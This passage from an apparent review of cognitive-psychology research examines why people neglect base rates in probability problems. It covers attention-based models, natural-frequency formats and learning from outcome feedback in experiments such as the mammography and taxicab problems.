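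If the causal account is right, experimenters could reduce base-rate neglect by telling participants why a base rate is high or what produces false positives. The evidence suggests that explaining false positives can help, but not reliably.

### Attention to one number at a time

Bordalo and colleagues begin by observing that answers to these problems cluster at a few values. In their version of the urn problem, a computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B with probability 75%. In urn A, 80% of the balls are green, and in urn B, 20% are. The computer draws a green ball, and participants estimate the probability that it came from urn A. Bayes' rule gives 57%. The average answer was 52%, but many people answered 25%, 50% or 80%.

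One explanation is that people attend to some features of a problem and neglect others, so they answer a simpler question than the one they were asked.

| What the person attends to | Question they answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of urn | How likely was the computer to pick urn A? | 25% |
| The colour of the ball | How much likelier is a green ball from A than from B? | 80% |
| Whether ball and urn match | How often does a ball match its urn's main colour? | 80% |
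| The urn and the colour | How likely is each urn to be picked and then give a green ball? | 57% |
| None of these | Which of two urns was it? | 50% |

In the model, a feature draws attention through its prominence, which depends on how the problem is worded, and its contrast, which measures how strongly it favours one answer over the other. Contrast is the difference between the two probabilities that the feature suggests, divided by their sum. The choice of urn has a contrast of (0.75 − 0.25) / 1, or 0.50, and the colour of the ball has a contrast of 0.60. Attending to both means comparing a 20% chance of "urn A and green" with a 15% chance of "urn B and green", which gives a contrast of only 0.14. When the two numbers point in opposite directions, combining them favours neither answer strongly, which would help to explain why so few people do it. The model adds prominence, contrast and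 a random term that differs between people, and each person attends to whatever has the highest total.

To test the effect of contrast, the economists set the base rate at 15% and raised the share of green balls in urn A from 70% to 90%. The share of people who answered with the base rate fell from 32.8% to 23.4%, and the share who answered with the proportion of green balls rose from 15.5% to 22.8%. Some people seem to have switched from one number to the other, whereas someone who gives each number a fixed weight would raise their estimate a little when the evidence gets stronger.

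Rewording had similar effects even though the numbers stayed the same. When the problem was about taxicabs and a witness, many more people answered 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. In another version, the economists kept the urns but named them "Green" and "Blue", and wrote that a marble matched the colour of its urn 80% of the time. For every ten people who gave the base rate, eight answered 80% with the original wording and 22 with the new wording. In the taxicab problem, however, more participants answered with the base rate when they read that the witness was "very unreliable" and right "only about 80% of the time", and that a "large majority" of cabs were Blue.

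Participants also described how they had reached their answers and picked from a list the features they had considered. Those who picked only the choice of urn were about 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. These reports are weaker evidence than the rewording experiments, because people gave them after answering and may have been justifying their answers. Another weakness is that the model has no rule for predicting how prominent a given wording will make a feature, so researchers have to judge this by intuition or measure it.

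Even so, this account explains the range of results better than the others. It can explain why the same person would neglect the base rate in one problem and the evidence in the next, which happened often when Bordalo and colleagues gave people both formats. The remedy it suggests is to make both numbers and both possible outcomes hard to overlook.

### How common is the evidence?

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that there is a second frequency that people can neglect. Besides the frequency of the outcome, a judge has to correct for the frequency of the cue, meaning the piece of evidence. Among the 1,000 defendants in the first section, 11% were rearrested, 60% of those had a certain criminal record, and 24.4% of all defendants had it. The probability of rearrest for someone with the record is

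0.60 × 0.11 / 0.244 = 27%

We multiply by 0.11 to correct for how common rearrest is, and divide by 0.244 to correct for how common the record is. This division does not appear in the odds form of Bayes' rule, because the probabilities of rearrest and no rearrest are both divided by 0.244, which cancels when we take their ratio.

Shavit gives each correction its own weight:

judged strength = g × [ln(hit rate) + u × ln(outcome frequency) − v × ln(cue frequency)]

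The hit rate is the share of positive cases that have the cue, here 60%, and g is a positive scaling factor. For a question about probability, u and v should both be 1. A u below 1 is ordinary base-rate neglect, and a v below 1 makes common cues look more predictive than they are. For example, suppose one cue appears 24 times and the outcome follows 18 times, while another appears 8 times and the outcome follows 6 times. Both are right 75% of the time, but someone who remembers only how often cue and outcome occurred together will think the first is much stronger.

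Psychologists who study how people learn from experience have called this error the cue-density effect since about 1980. In a 2011 experiment by Vadillo and colleagues, which Shavit describes, the outcome followed a common cue 59% of the time and a rare cue 81% of the time. People who had seen the common cue still gave higher predictions of the outcome.

Whether a study can detect this failure depends on how participants answer. A risk estimate on a scale from 0 to 100 reflects the cue's frequency. If participants instead choose between "rearrested" and "not rearrested" for the same defendant by comparing the strength of the two possibilities, the cue's frequency contributes equally to both and cancels, so their choices would be the same whether v was 0 or 1. The frequency does matter if participants say "yes" whenever the case for rearrest feels strong enough, because they are comparing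 one strength with a fixed threshold. Asking which of two cues is the better predictor can also reveal the failure, provided that one cue is more common than the other.

Shavit's central prediction is that people's judgements will require two separate weights, not one shared by both corrections. Shavit has designed a rating experiment to test this, but nobody has run it. The equation describes where an error lies but does not explain what happens in people's minds, so it could be true alongside any of the other accounts.

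### What the explanations predict for the two remedies

The researchers behind these accounts did not all make predictions about both remedies, but the accounts have different implications for them.

| Explanation | Stating natural frequencies | Showing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Little help if the description still fits a stereotype | Helps if people often see resemblance mislead them |
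| Inverse fallacy | Large benefit, because the counts run from evidence to outcome | Large benefit if people notice how often the outcome follows the evidence |
| Missing causes | Little help if the false positives remain unexplained | Helps if people can see what causes the false positives |
| Selective attention | Helps if the wording draws attention to both outcomes | Helps only if it draws attention to what people had overlooked |
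| Two weights | Helps if the counts include everyone who has the cue | Helps if people also notice when the cue appears without the outcome |

Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, review the research on these problems and conclude that natural frequencies can improve people's reasoning. This favours the inverse fallacy and selective attention over resemblance as explanations, at least for problems made up of numbers. Writing only the base rate as a count may not be enough, because people in the lawyer-engineer experiment saw it in that form and still gave it very little weight. Natural frequencies also have to include the evidence, as in "20 green balls in urn A and 15 in urn B".

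Bordalo and colleagues found that people can still answer wrongly when given complete counts. More people gave the correct answer of 57% when the problem listed the number of balls of each colour in each urn. But when the question mentioned only urn A, the most common answer became 20%, the share of all balls that are green and in urn A. Neither resemblance nor the inverse fallacy predicts this answer, which is below the 25% base rate even though a green ball is evidence for urn A. In Shavit's equation, it corresponds to u = 1 and v = 0, which means that these people used the base rate but did not divide by the frequency of green balls.

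The accounts also lead to different predictions about how much people learn from outcomes. A record of past cases shows how often the outcome occurs when the evidence is present. People whose only mistake is to confuse this probability with the probability of the evidence given the outcome should be able to correct it quickly from the record. If the cause is selective attention, people may look at the same record and keep their first answer. Bordalo and colleagues cite work by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which many participants stayed close to their first answers despite such feedback.

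## Does stating the numbers as frequencies help?

People solve problems like the mammography problem more often when all the numbers are counts from one group of people, but most still answer wrongly. These problems also give every number needed to apply Bayes' rule, whereas an experimenter who shows participants a detailed description of a real person can usually state only the base rate.

### The mammography problem in percentages and in counts

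In the mammography problem from the previous section, 1% of women have cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. We want the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. With percentages, this takes five steps:

1. Subtract 1% from 100%, which leaves 99% of women without cancer.
2. Multiply 1% by 80% to get 0.8%, the share of all women who have cancer and test positive.
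3. Multiply 99% by 9.6% to get 9.5%, the share of all women who test positive without having cancer.
4. Add 0.8% and 9.5% to get 10.3%, the share of all women who test positive.
5. Divide 0.8% by 10.3% to get 7.8%.

When the problem is stated in counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of these 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Readers only have to do the last two steps, adding 8 and 95 to get 103 positive tests, then dividing 8 by 103 to get 7.8%. Whoever wrote the problem has already done the subtraction and both multiplications.

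Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. A doctor could collect them by following 1,000 women and noting who had cancer and who tested positive. The 8 and the 95 already reflect the base rate. For example, the 8 are the 10 women with cancer minus the two the test misses. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, point out that a reader can therefore ignore the statement that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and still answer correctly.

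Not all counts include the base rate. For example, 80 of every 100 women with cancer test positive, as do about 10 of every 100 women without cancer. These counts describe two separate groups of equal size, so they don't show how common cancer is. Someone who divides 80 by the total of 90 gets 89%, which would be right only if half of the women tested had cancer. To correct this, they would have to bring in the base rate by multiplying, just as with percentages.

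### What the experiments found

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved 15 problems twice, in different versions a week apart, and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the Bayes' rule result, allowing for rounding, and the student's written reasoning showed a valid method.

The problems used either percentages or natural frequencies. They also gave either the usual three numbers or only two, such as the 103 women in 1,000 who test positive and the 8 in 1,000 who test positive and have cancer.

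| Numbers in the problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three (base rate, hit rate, false positive rate) | 16% | 46% |
| Two (all positive tests, positive tests with cancer) | 28% | 50% |

In this design, cutting three percentages to two raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, while converting all three to counts raised it by 30 points. Natural frequencies therefore do not help merely by leaving the reader with fewer numbers.

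The students' notes also show that they neglected the base rate less often when problems used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage identified two main methods that leave out the base rate. One was to answer with the hit rate or something close to it, and the other was to subtract the false positive rate from the hit rate. In the three-number problems, students used these methods in 30% of answers when the numbers were percentages and 13% when they were natural frequencies.

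A second experiment, with 15 students in Konstanz, tested whether describing a group instead of an individual is enough to help. Half of the problems gave the probability that a woman has cancer, and the other half gave the percentage of women who have it. The students solved 66 of 540 problems in the first form and 60 of 540 in the second. Describing a group made no difference when the numbers were still percentages.

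Natural frequencies also help experts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians gave the Bayesian answer in 10% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies, and that the gain appeared in all four diagnostic tasks. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes a colon cancer problem in which the gain was especially large. In the problem, 0.3% of people have the disease, the test detects half of the cases, and 3% of healthy people test positive, so a person who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having the disease. Of 24 physicians given percentages, 1 found this answer, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 given natural frequencies, 16 found it.

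McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, presented a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) covering 90 effects from 30 papers. In the version they published in 2017, average accuracy was 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies therefore made correct answers about six times as common, but about three in four people still answered incorrectly.

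### Why do natural frequencies help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave two reasons why frequencies should help. The arithmetic is simpler, and the mind may have evolved to work with counts, because for most of human history people learned how common things were by meeting cases one after another. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century.

The main rival is the nested-sets account, which Barbey and Sloman defended in 2007. On this account, natural frequencies help because they make it easy to see which groups contain which. The 8 women with cancer and a positive test are part of both the 10 with cancer and the 103 with a positive test. If the account is right, anything else that makes these groups visible should also help, whether or not it involves counting. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson,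 2026) reviews both sides.

Both accounts predict that people will do better with natural frequencies than with percentages, so researchers have looked for cases in which the predictions differ. Girotto and Gonzalez (2001) did this by writing problems about one person's "chances". A problem might say that a woman has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, and that 8 of these 10 go with a positive test. This wording makes the groups clear without reporting a count of women. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, cite this work as support for the view that such wording can help as much as natural frequencies.

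This evidence is not decisive, because people can read "8 chances" as a count. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) describes a study by Brase in which a sizeable minority read chances this way and were more likely to answer correctly.

Fenwick and colleagues review a more informative training study, in which some students practised with problems about frequencies and others with problems about chances. Both groups used diagrams. Afterwards, between 64% and 74% answered correctly. The results were about five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. In other experiments, more lifelike pictures worked no better than simple ones, although they should work better if the mind evolved to count objects.

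Counts can be a disadvantage when the question asks for a joint probability, such as the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect*, found that natural frequencies had no general advantage for such questions, and that people did better with probabilities when the information was in a two-by-two table. The table of probabilities already contains the joint probability, whereas a reader of the table of counts has to find two numbers and combine them. This reversal fits the idea that people do better when there are fewer steps, and is hard to explain if the mind has a general preference for counts.

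Making it clear which group each number describes is not enough on its own either. Sirota and colleagues did this for a screening problem in one of their experiments, using the same wording for natural frequencies and percentages. With natural frequencies, 23% of people answered correctly, compared with 4% for percentages, even though the experimenters had chosen numbers that were easy to multiply.

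Brase and Hill judged that the evidence clearly favours Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's approach over the one Kahneman and Tversky began. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage have argued that visible groups and simpler arithmetic were part of their theory from the start, so the two sides agree on more than the debate suggests. Natural frequencies make the groups visible and the arithmetic simpler, which means the writer of the problem has already done part of the reader's work. This can account for most of these results without the claim about evolution.

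### Why most people still fail

Some people lose the benefit of frequencies by turning them back into probabilities. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked 180 German university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, to solve one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, and to write down their calculations. In 49% of the problems with natural frequencies, students converted the counts to probabilities before calculating. They solved 9% of these problems, compared with 61% when they kept the counts.

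Students also did the reverse, converting percentages into counts in 18% of the problems that used percentages. These attempts succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 13% when students kept the percentages. The method students used predicted success better than the format of the problem.

Weber and colleagues attribute this to the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from noticing an easier one. German schools teach probability mainly through percentages and formulas, and some students may feel that counting people is not proper mathematics. The students chose their own methods, but the better mathematicians do not seem to have favoured counts. The group with the strongest mathematical training solved 50% of the problems, against 21% for the rest, but was no more likely to use counts.

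Natural frequencies also help people who are good with numbers more than people who are not. Chapman and Liu gave 346 American college students one problem in each format and a test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Both halves of the group did better with natural frequencies, by about 25 percentage points for the more numerate half and 8 points for the less numerate half. One common mistake was to give the right number out of the wrong total. In a problem about drunk drivers and accidents, some students answered 55 out of 10,000 trips when the correct answer was 55 out of the 555 trips with a drunk driver.

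The general public often does worse than students. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (Pighin, Filimon and Tentori, 2024) reports three online studies that gave 2,238 people problems stated in natural frequencies. Accuracy was 17%, 17% and 14%. In the second study, people could choose from a list that included the correct answer, but this did not help.

Sirota and colleagues ran seven online experiments with 4,909 British adults and found that accuracy depended heavily on the wording. With the wording from earlier studies, only 1% to 4% of people answered correctly, even though the numbers were natural frequencies. Clearer wording raised this to between 10% and 28%. For example, the standard version of a problem about Down syndrome says that 799 of every 9,985 "such women" have a positive result. The clearer version introduces them with "In addition to those 12 women",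 which reminds readers of the true positives and implies that the two numbers should be added.

Most people failed to work out from the text which calculation to do. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, since 87% of the same people gave the right answer when they saw the calculation on its own, as 12 out of (12 + 799). Explaining what causes false positives, the remedy that the causal account suggests, did not reliably help either.

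The table compares these groups.

| Participants | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Salzburg students, three-number problems (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | 16% | 46% |
| German university students (Weber and colleagues) | 20% | 36% |
| More numerate college students (Chapman and Liu) | 1% and 7% | 27% and 31% |
| Less numerate college students (Chapman and Liu) | 0% and 1% | 7% and 10% |
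| British adults online, standard wording (Sirota and colleagues) | 0.5% to 3% | 1% to 4% |
| British adults online, clearer wording (Sirota and colleagues) | 4% | 10% to 28% |

Differences in scoring and in the problems themselves explain some of this variation. Even so, an experimenter who recruits participants online should not expect the 46% that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found among students.

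### What people can learn to do

Fenwick and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to formats and too little to how people become good at these problems. They see natural frequencies as an aid for beginners, who know few methods. People with more training may do well in either format.

Woike and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in percentages. Six rules, including Bayes' rule, accounted for about 64% of the answers. People whose answers matched Bayes' rule took longer and usually reported using all three numbers in the problem. This suggests that people choose among several methods, although a correct answer does not show exactly how someone reached it.

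People can be taught to restate percentages as counts. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught one group to do this and another to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Before training, almost nobody could solve the problems. Immediately afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct in the formula group and 75% to 90% in the counts group. Five weeks later, accuracy had fallen to about 20% in the formula group but remained high in the counts group. When the researchers offered a reward for good performance, however, people who had learned the formula kept their accuracy at about 70%, and some of them said they had practised.

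People who know the subject and have a good diagram can do almost as well with probabilities as with natural frequencies. Advanced medical students who saw all the relevant numbers in a diagram solved 70% to 73% of problems with probabilities and about 80% with natural frequencies. They only had to find the right number, which is easier than calculating it. Fenwick and colleagues propose comparing experts with beginners to learn which methods successful people use, but most of that work has yet to be done.

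### From neglecting the base rate to copying it

Natural frequencies also change which mistakes people make. In the first study by Pighin and colleagues, the most common identifiable mistake was to ignore the evidence and answer with the base rate alone, as 19% of people did. Only 9% ignored the base rate and answered with the hit rate, which is the typical mistake when the mammography problem is given in percentages.

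Judging answers by how close they are to the correct one can make natural frequencies look more effective than they are. In the problem used in the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 people have diabetes. A genetic test is positive for 95 of them and for 4,950 of the other 9,900, so the correct answer for the share of people with a positive test who have diabetes is 95 out of 5,045, or 1.9%. The median error was 53 percentage points with probabilities and about 1 point with natural frequencies in the standard wording. But only 2 of the 198 people who read the natural frequencies answered correctly, compared with 7 of the 205 who read probabilities. Of the 84 answers between 1% and 2% in the natural-frequency group, 70 repeated the base rate of 1%.

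Copying the base rate worked well here because the test was so weak that the correct answer stayed close to 1%. In the last experiment, the base rate was again 1%, but the correct answer was 29%. The median error with natural frequencies in the standard wording was 28 points, almost exactly the difference between the base rate and the correct answer. An experiment testing whether people combine the base rate with the evidence therefore needs some cases with strong evidence.

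### A full set of counts or only the base rate?

An experimenter has to know the base rate, hit rate and false positive rate to write a problem in natural frequencies. Medical researchers can measure all three for a screening test. But when participants read a defendant's age, criminal history, current charge and other details, nobody knows the hit rate and false positive rate of the whole description.

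Counting defendants is impractical when each case has many details. Ten yes-or-no details have 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination needs one count for defendants who were rearrested and another for those who were not, for a total of 2,048 counts. A sample of 1,000 defendants would average less than one person per combination. Natural frequencies can still help in problems somewhat more complex than a single test. Hoffrage and colleagues found that they raised medical students' accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points in problems with up to three tests, or with three possible results or diseases. These problems are still far simpler than a case file, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage themselves doubted that natural frequencies would help when several pieces of evidence depend on each other.

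Stating the frequencies for a single detail instead would give participants the answer for that detail, so the experiment would no longer test how they weigh it. For example, among the 1,000 defendants in the first section, 244 had a certain criminal record, and 66 of these were rearrested.

With a detailed description, the experimenter can therefore usually state only the base rate, for example that "11 of every 100 defendants are rearrested". This looks like a natural frequency, but Hoffrage and colleagues stress that a ratio such as "1 of 10" is not one when it stands alone. Natural frequencies have meaning only in relation to the other counts from the same group. The difference is clear from what participants still have to do:

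- With full counts, they add 66 and 178 to get 244, then divide 66 by 244.
- With only the base rate, they judge how much more typical the description is of defendants who are rearrested than of those who are not, then combine this judgement with the 11%.

The second task is as hard as it would be with the base rate given as a percentage. The experimenter has done none of the multiplication for participants, who also cannot see how many defendants with the same description were rearrested. The two best-supported explanations of why natural frequencies help therefore do not apply. The rise from 4% to 24% is not evidence that a base rate stated as a frequency will, on its own, have a similar effect, for example in experiments on recidivism prediction.

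The lawyer-engineer experiment is a closer comparison, and its participants gave the base rate very little weight even though they read it as a count.

Writing the base rate as a count could also change how large the risk seems. Chapman and Liu describe a 2006 study by Peters and colleagues in which less numerate people rated a risk of 10 out of 100 as larger than a risk of 10%, while more numerate people rated the two about equally. If this also holds for base rates, "11 of every 100" and "11%" could lead to different estimates.

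A stated base rate may still be useful, because participants who don't know how common rearrest is cannot give it the right weight. But some may copy the stated rate as their estimate for every defendant. As in the first section's example, answering 11% every time gives perfect calibration and a good Brier score without using the descriptions. To detect this, an experimenter has to check whether participants still give higher estimates to the defendants who are more likely to be rearrested.

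## Does seeing real outcomes teach people the base rate?

When people see what happened in case after case, their judgements usually move towards the true frequencies, though often slowly and only part of the way. They learn less if they start with a confident wrong answer, and many people form one as soon as they read the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence.

Outcome feedback means telling participants what happened in each case after they judge it. This feedback can make it unnecessary for them to combine the base rate with the evidence.

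### Learning a frequency without Bayes' rule

In the first section, we used Bayes' rule to calculate that police rearrest 27% of defendants with a certain criminal record. Someone who follows such defendants one after another can learn this without the rule or the numbers that go into it, by noticing that police rearrest about 27 of every 100. The 27% already reflects the base rate, as natural frequencies do.

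The learner does not even have to count. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with an error-correction rule, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

A rearrest counts as 100% and no rearrest as 0%. Suppose someone ignores the base rate, starts with an estimate of 75% and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the next defendant with the record stays out of trouble, the estimate falls by a tenth of 75 points, to 67.5%. If police rearrest the defendant, it rises by a tenth of 25 points, to 77.5%. Staying out of trouble is much more common, so the first update lowers the estimate by 4.8 points on average. The rises and falls balance only when the estimate reaches 27%.

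After the learner has seen 20 defendants with the record, the estimate will average about 33%. Only about 24% of defendants have the record, so this takes around 80 cases. The estimate also never settles completely, because even at 27%, a single rearrest raises it to about 34%. A lower learning rate would make the estimate steadier but slower to change.

### Diagnosing a rare disease

Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, tested whether people learn this way. Nineteen participants each diagnosed 250 imaginary patients with one to four symptoms, such as a bloody nose or puffy eyes. Every patient had one of two fictitious diseases, a rare one that affected 25% of patients or a common one that affected 75%. After each diagnosis, participants saw the correct answer.

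By the last 50 patients in Gluck and Bower's experiment, participants chose the rare disease about as often as patients with the same symptoms had it. The two rates differed by an average of 3 percentage points across the combinations of symptoms. For example, patients with all four symptoms had the rare disease 25% of the time, and participants chose it 27% of the time. Having all four symptoms was equally likely with either disease, so someone who ignored the base rate would have chosen the rare disease half the time.

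Psychologists call this pattern probability matching. It reflects the base rate but gives fewer correct answers than always choosing the likelier option. For patients with all four symptoms, always choosing the common disease is right 75% of the time, while matching the frequencies is right only 62.5% of the time. With more practice, people tend to choose the likelier option more consistently. In *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel describe an experiment in which one option was right 70% of the time. Participants chose it about 70% of the time at first and 90% of the time between rounds 51 and 150.

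After the last patient, Gluck and Bower asked participants to estimate what percentage of patients with a given symptom had each disease. One symptom appeared in 69% of patients with the rare disease and 23% of those with the common disease. This likelihood ratio of 3 offsets the rare disease's prior odds of 1 to 3, so half of the patients with the symptom had the rare disease. The average estimate was 67%, while ignoring the base rate completely would give 75%. The same people whose choices had followed the base rate partly neglected it in their estimates.

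Gluck and Bower explain this with a model in which symptoms compete. Each symptom has a weight, and the prediction for a patient is the sum of the weights of the symptoms present. The error in that prediction then changes all of these weights together. When a patient had the common disease, this symptom usually appeared alongside others that already predicted the common disease, so the error was small and the symptom's weight hardly changed. When a patient had the rare disease, those other symptoms were present less often, so the error was larger and the weight moved further towards the rare disease. The symptom ended up as evidence for the rare disease even though it occurred equally often with both.

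Participants may also have misunderstood the question as asking only about patients who had this symptom and no other. Among those patients, 67% had the rare disease, which is exactly the average estimate. But this misunderstanding can't fully explain the result, because participants overestimated the probability of the rare disease for all four symptoms, and for two of them the misunderstanding would have made the estimates too low.

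### When feedback fails to remove neglect

Goodie and Fantino studied base-rate neglect in the 1990s with a matching task. As Esponda and colleagues describe such experiments, a participant sees a cue, such as a colour, chooses between two options, such as green and blue, and then learns whether the choice was right. Nobody tells participants the base rate or how reliable the cue is. With the taxicab problem's figures, "blue" would be the right choice after 59% of green cues, so a participant who always chose green after a green cue would be neglecting the base rate.

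Goodie and Fantino found that neglect could persist despite the feedback. One plausible reason is that people have a strong habit of matching like with like. No single round can show that the habit is wrong, because it succeeds 41% of the time in this example. Participants also had to rely on memory, since the instructions asked them not to use pencil and paper. In other experiments of this type, people have often learned to make better choices, so neglect is a possible but not typical result of such training.

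Whether people use the base rate also depends on what they see. In a 1982 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach, which Esponda and colleagues review, one group saw both the evidence and the outcome for a series of cases, and used the base rate when they later estimated probabilities. Another group saw only the outcomes of 100 cases and read how reliable the evidence was. They could have learned the base rate from those outcomes, but they did not use it. Seeing how often something happens may therefore teach people the base rate without teaching them how to combine it with evidence.

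### Reading statistics and seeing cases

Armstrong and Spaniol (2017), in *Experienced Probabilities Increase Understanding of Diagnostic Test Results*, gave 80 younger and 80 older adults information about screening tests for two fictitious diseases. Some read the statistics in a passage. Others watched a slideshow of individual cases that showed how common the disease was and how often the test was positive or negative. Those who read the passage overestimated the chance that a person with a positive test has the disease. Both age groups made more accurate estimates after the slideshow.

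In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) gave two problems of this kind to 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11, and found a very large difference between two ways of presenting them. Half of each age group read the problems with probabilities. For the other half, an experimenter shuffled a deck of cards representing the cases, drew them one at a time and sorted them into groups on the table.

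| Participants | Correct after reading probabilities | Correct after seeing the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18% | 79% |
| Children | 3% | 53% |

Children who saw the cards did much better than adults who read the probabilities, but experience was not the only difference. The cards stayed on the table, already sorted, so participants could count the relevant ones instead of remembering them. Participants who saw the cards also answered with frequencies, while the others answered with probabilities. Some of the improvement therefore probably has the same cause as the benefit of natural frequencies. Participants in these two studies also saw the cases before answering, whereas outcome feedback comes after each judgement and can show people that they were wrong.

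These comparisons help explain an old disagreement about human reasoning. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, point out that psychologists in the 1960s had a fairly high opinion of people's statistical intuitions, while those in the 1970s had a low one. The earlier researchers typically let people see evidence piece by piece, whereas the later ones mostly gave them written problems.

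### Two hundred rounds of the taxicab problem

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tests what happens when people know the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence and also see outcomes. It uses the numbers of the taxicab problem with a more neutral story. A computer draws one of 100 projects, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures, and runs a test that gives the right result 80% of the time. Participants estimate the chance that the project is a success if the test is positive and if it is negative. The correct answers are 41% and 4%. Someone who ignores the base rate answers 80% and 20%.

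The main experiment split 128 students into two groups of 64. One group knew the base rate and the reliability of the test, while the other knew only that some projects were successes and that the test had some fixed reliability. After giving their first estimates, both groups repeated the task for another 199 rounds, with a new draw each time. They saw the test result and the true outcome in every round, and a record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates.

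In the first round, 56% of the students who knew the numbers gave exactly the answers that ignore the base rate, and only 5% gave the correct ones. The group's average estimate after a positive test was 64%. By round 200 it had fallen to 54%, still 13 points too high. The students made most of this progress in the first 100 rounds.

The students who did not know the numbers could only guess at first, and 45% of them answered 50% to both questions. The group's average answer for a positive test fell from 60% to 46%, which was closer to the correct answer than the final average of the students who knew the numbers.

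The averages don't show that the people who knew the numbers were split. By the end, 36% of them gave estimates within 10 points of the frequencies they had observed, and 34% gave estimates within 10 points of the answers that ignore the base rate. Among the people who didn't know the numbers, 59% gave estimates close to the observed frequencies.

Students who had ignored the base rate in the first round accounted for the whole difference between the groups. After 200 rounds, their average estimate for a positive test was 15 points higher than that of students who had never known the numbers. Those who knew the numbers but had started with some other answer finished about as close to the truth as the uninformed group, and learned faster. Knowing the numbers therefore holds back only people who use them to reach a plausible wrong answer.

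### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues suspected that these students were too sure of their first answer to learn from the outcomes. They repeated the experiment, and the only change was that the computer told participants after the first round if their answers were wrong. It didn't tell them why, or what the right answers were. This message lowered the final average after a positive test from 54% to 43%. Participants who had ignored the base rate at first ended at 45% and the others at 41%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who neglect the base rate can therefore learn from outcomes, at least once they doubt their answer.

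Another version measured how much feedback people wanted. Participants could lock in their estimates at any point and stop seeing outcomes, but doing so did not let them leave early. Among those who knew the numbers, half chose to see more than 20 rounds and 4% saw all 200. Among those who did not know them, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200.

Twenty rounds contain only about six positive tests on average, too few to reliably tell 41% from 80%. But stopping early is not always a sign of overconfidence. Someone who can work out the correct answer from the numbers doesn't need to see many outcomes. Participants who had not ignored the base rate stopped about as early as those who had.

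In two further groups, the economists made the feedback easier to use. They showed people a table of how often each test result had occurred with each outcome, along with the percentage of successes after positive and after negative tests. This helped people whether or not they knew the numbers.

| What participants knew and saw | Average estimate after a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Base rate and reliability | 54% |
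| Neither number | 46% |
| Both numbers, plus a message that the first answer was wrong | 43% |
| Both numbers, plus a running summary of outcomes | 44% |
| Neither number, plus a running summary of outcomes | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

The summary gave participants almost exactly the figure they had to estimate, so the improvement does not show that they understood base rates better. Even so, 8% of those who knew the numbers and saw the summary ignored the base rate in both the first and last rounds.

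To separate the effects of confidence and attention, Esponda and colleagues used a model in which a person's estimate is a weighted average of the first answer and the observed frequency:

estimate = (c × first answer + a × n × observed frequency) / (c + a × n)

Here n is the number of positive tests the person has seen. Confidence, c, is the number of observations that carry as much weight for them as their first answer, and attention, a, is the share of the feedback they take in. By assuming that participants took in all the feedback when they had the running summary, the economists could estimate confidence first and then attention.

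Participants who knew the numbers had a confidence of 4.2 and an attention of 0.10 for positive tests, compared with 2.2 and 0.18 for the others. By round 200, the average participant had seen 59 positive tests, but those who knew the numbers had learned from them as if they had seen only about six.

With these values, the model gives final estimates of 50.6% for people who knew the numbers and 44.3% for those who did not, both slightly below the real averages. If we raise the first group's attention to 0.18 and leave its confidence unchanged, its estimate falls to 47.5%, which closes about half of the gap. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in an earlier version of *Mental Models and Learning*, likewise attributed roughly half of the difference to attention and the rest to confidence. The split depends on the model's assumptions that inattention means seeing fewer cases and that people remember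 the proportions correctly.

### What carries over to a new problem

Someone can learn from outcomes that the answer is about 41% without learning why. By the end, the two original groups had also seen a summary of 1,000 further rounds, and almost everyone's estimates were close to correct. The economists then gave both groups a new problem to find out whether they had understood their mistake. In it, 95% of projects were successes and the test was right 85% of the time. This time everyone knew both numbers but saw no outcomes.

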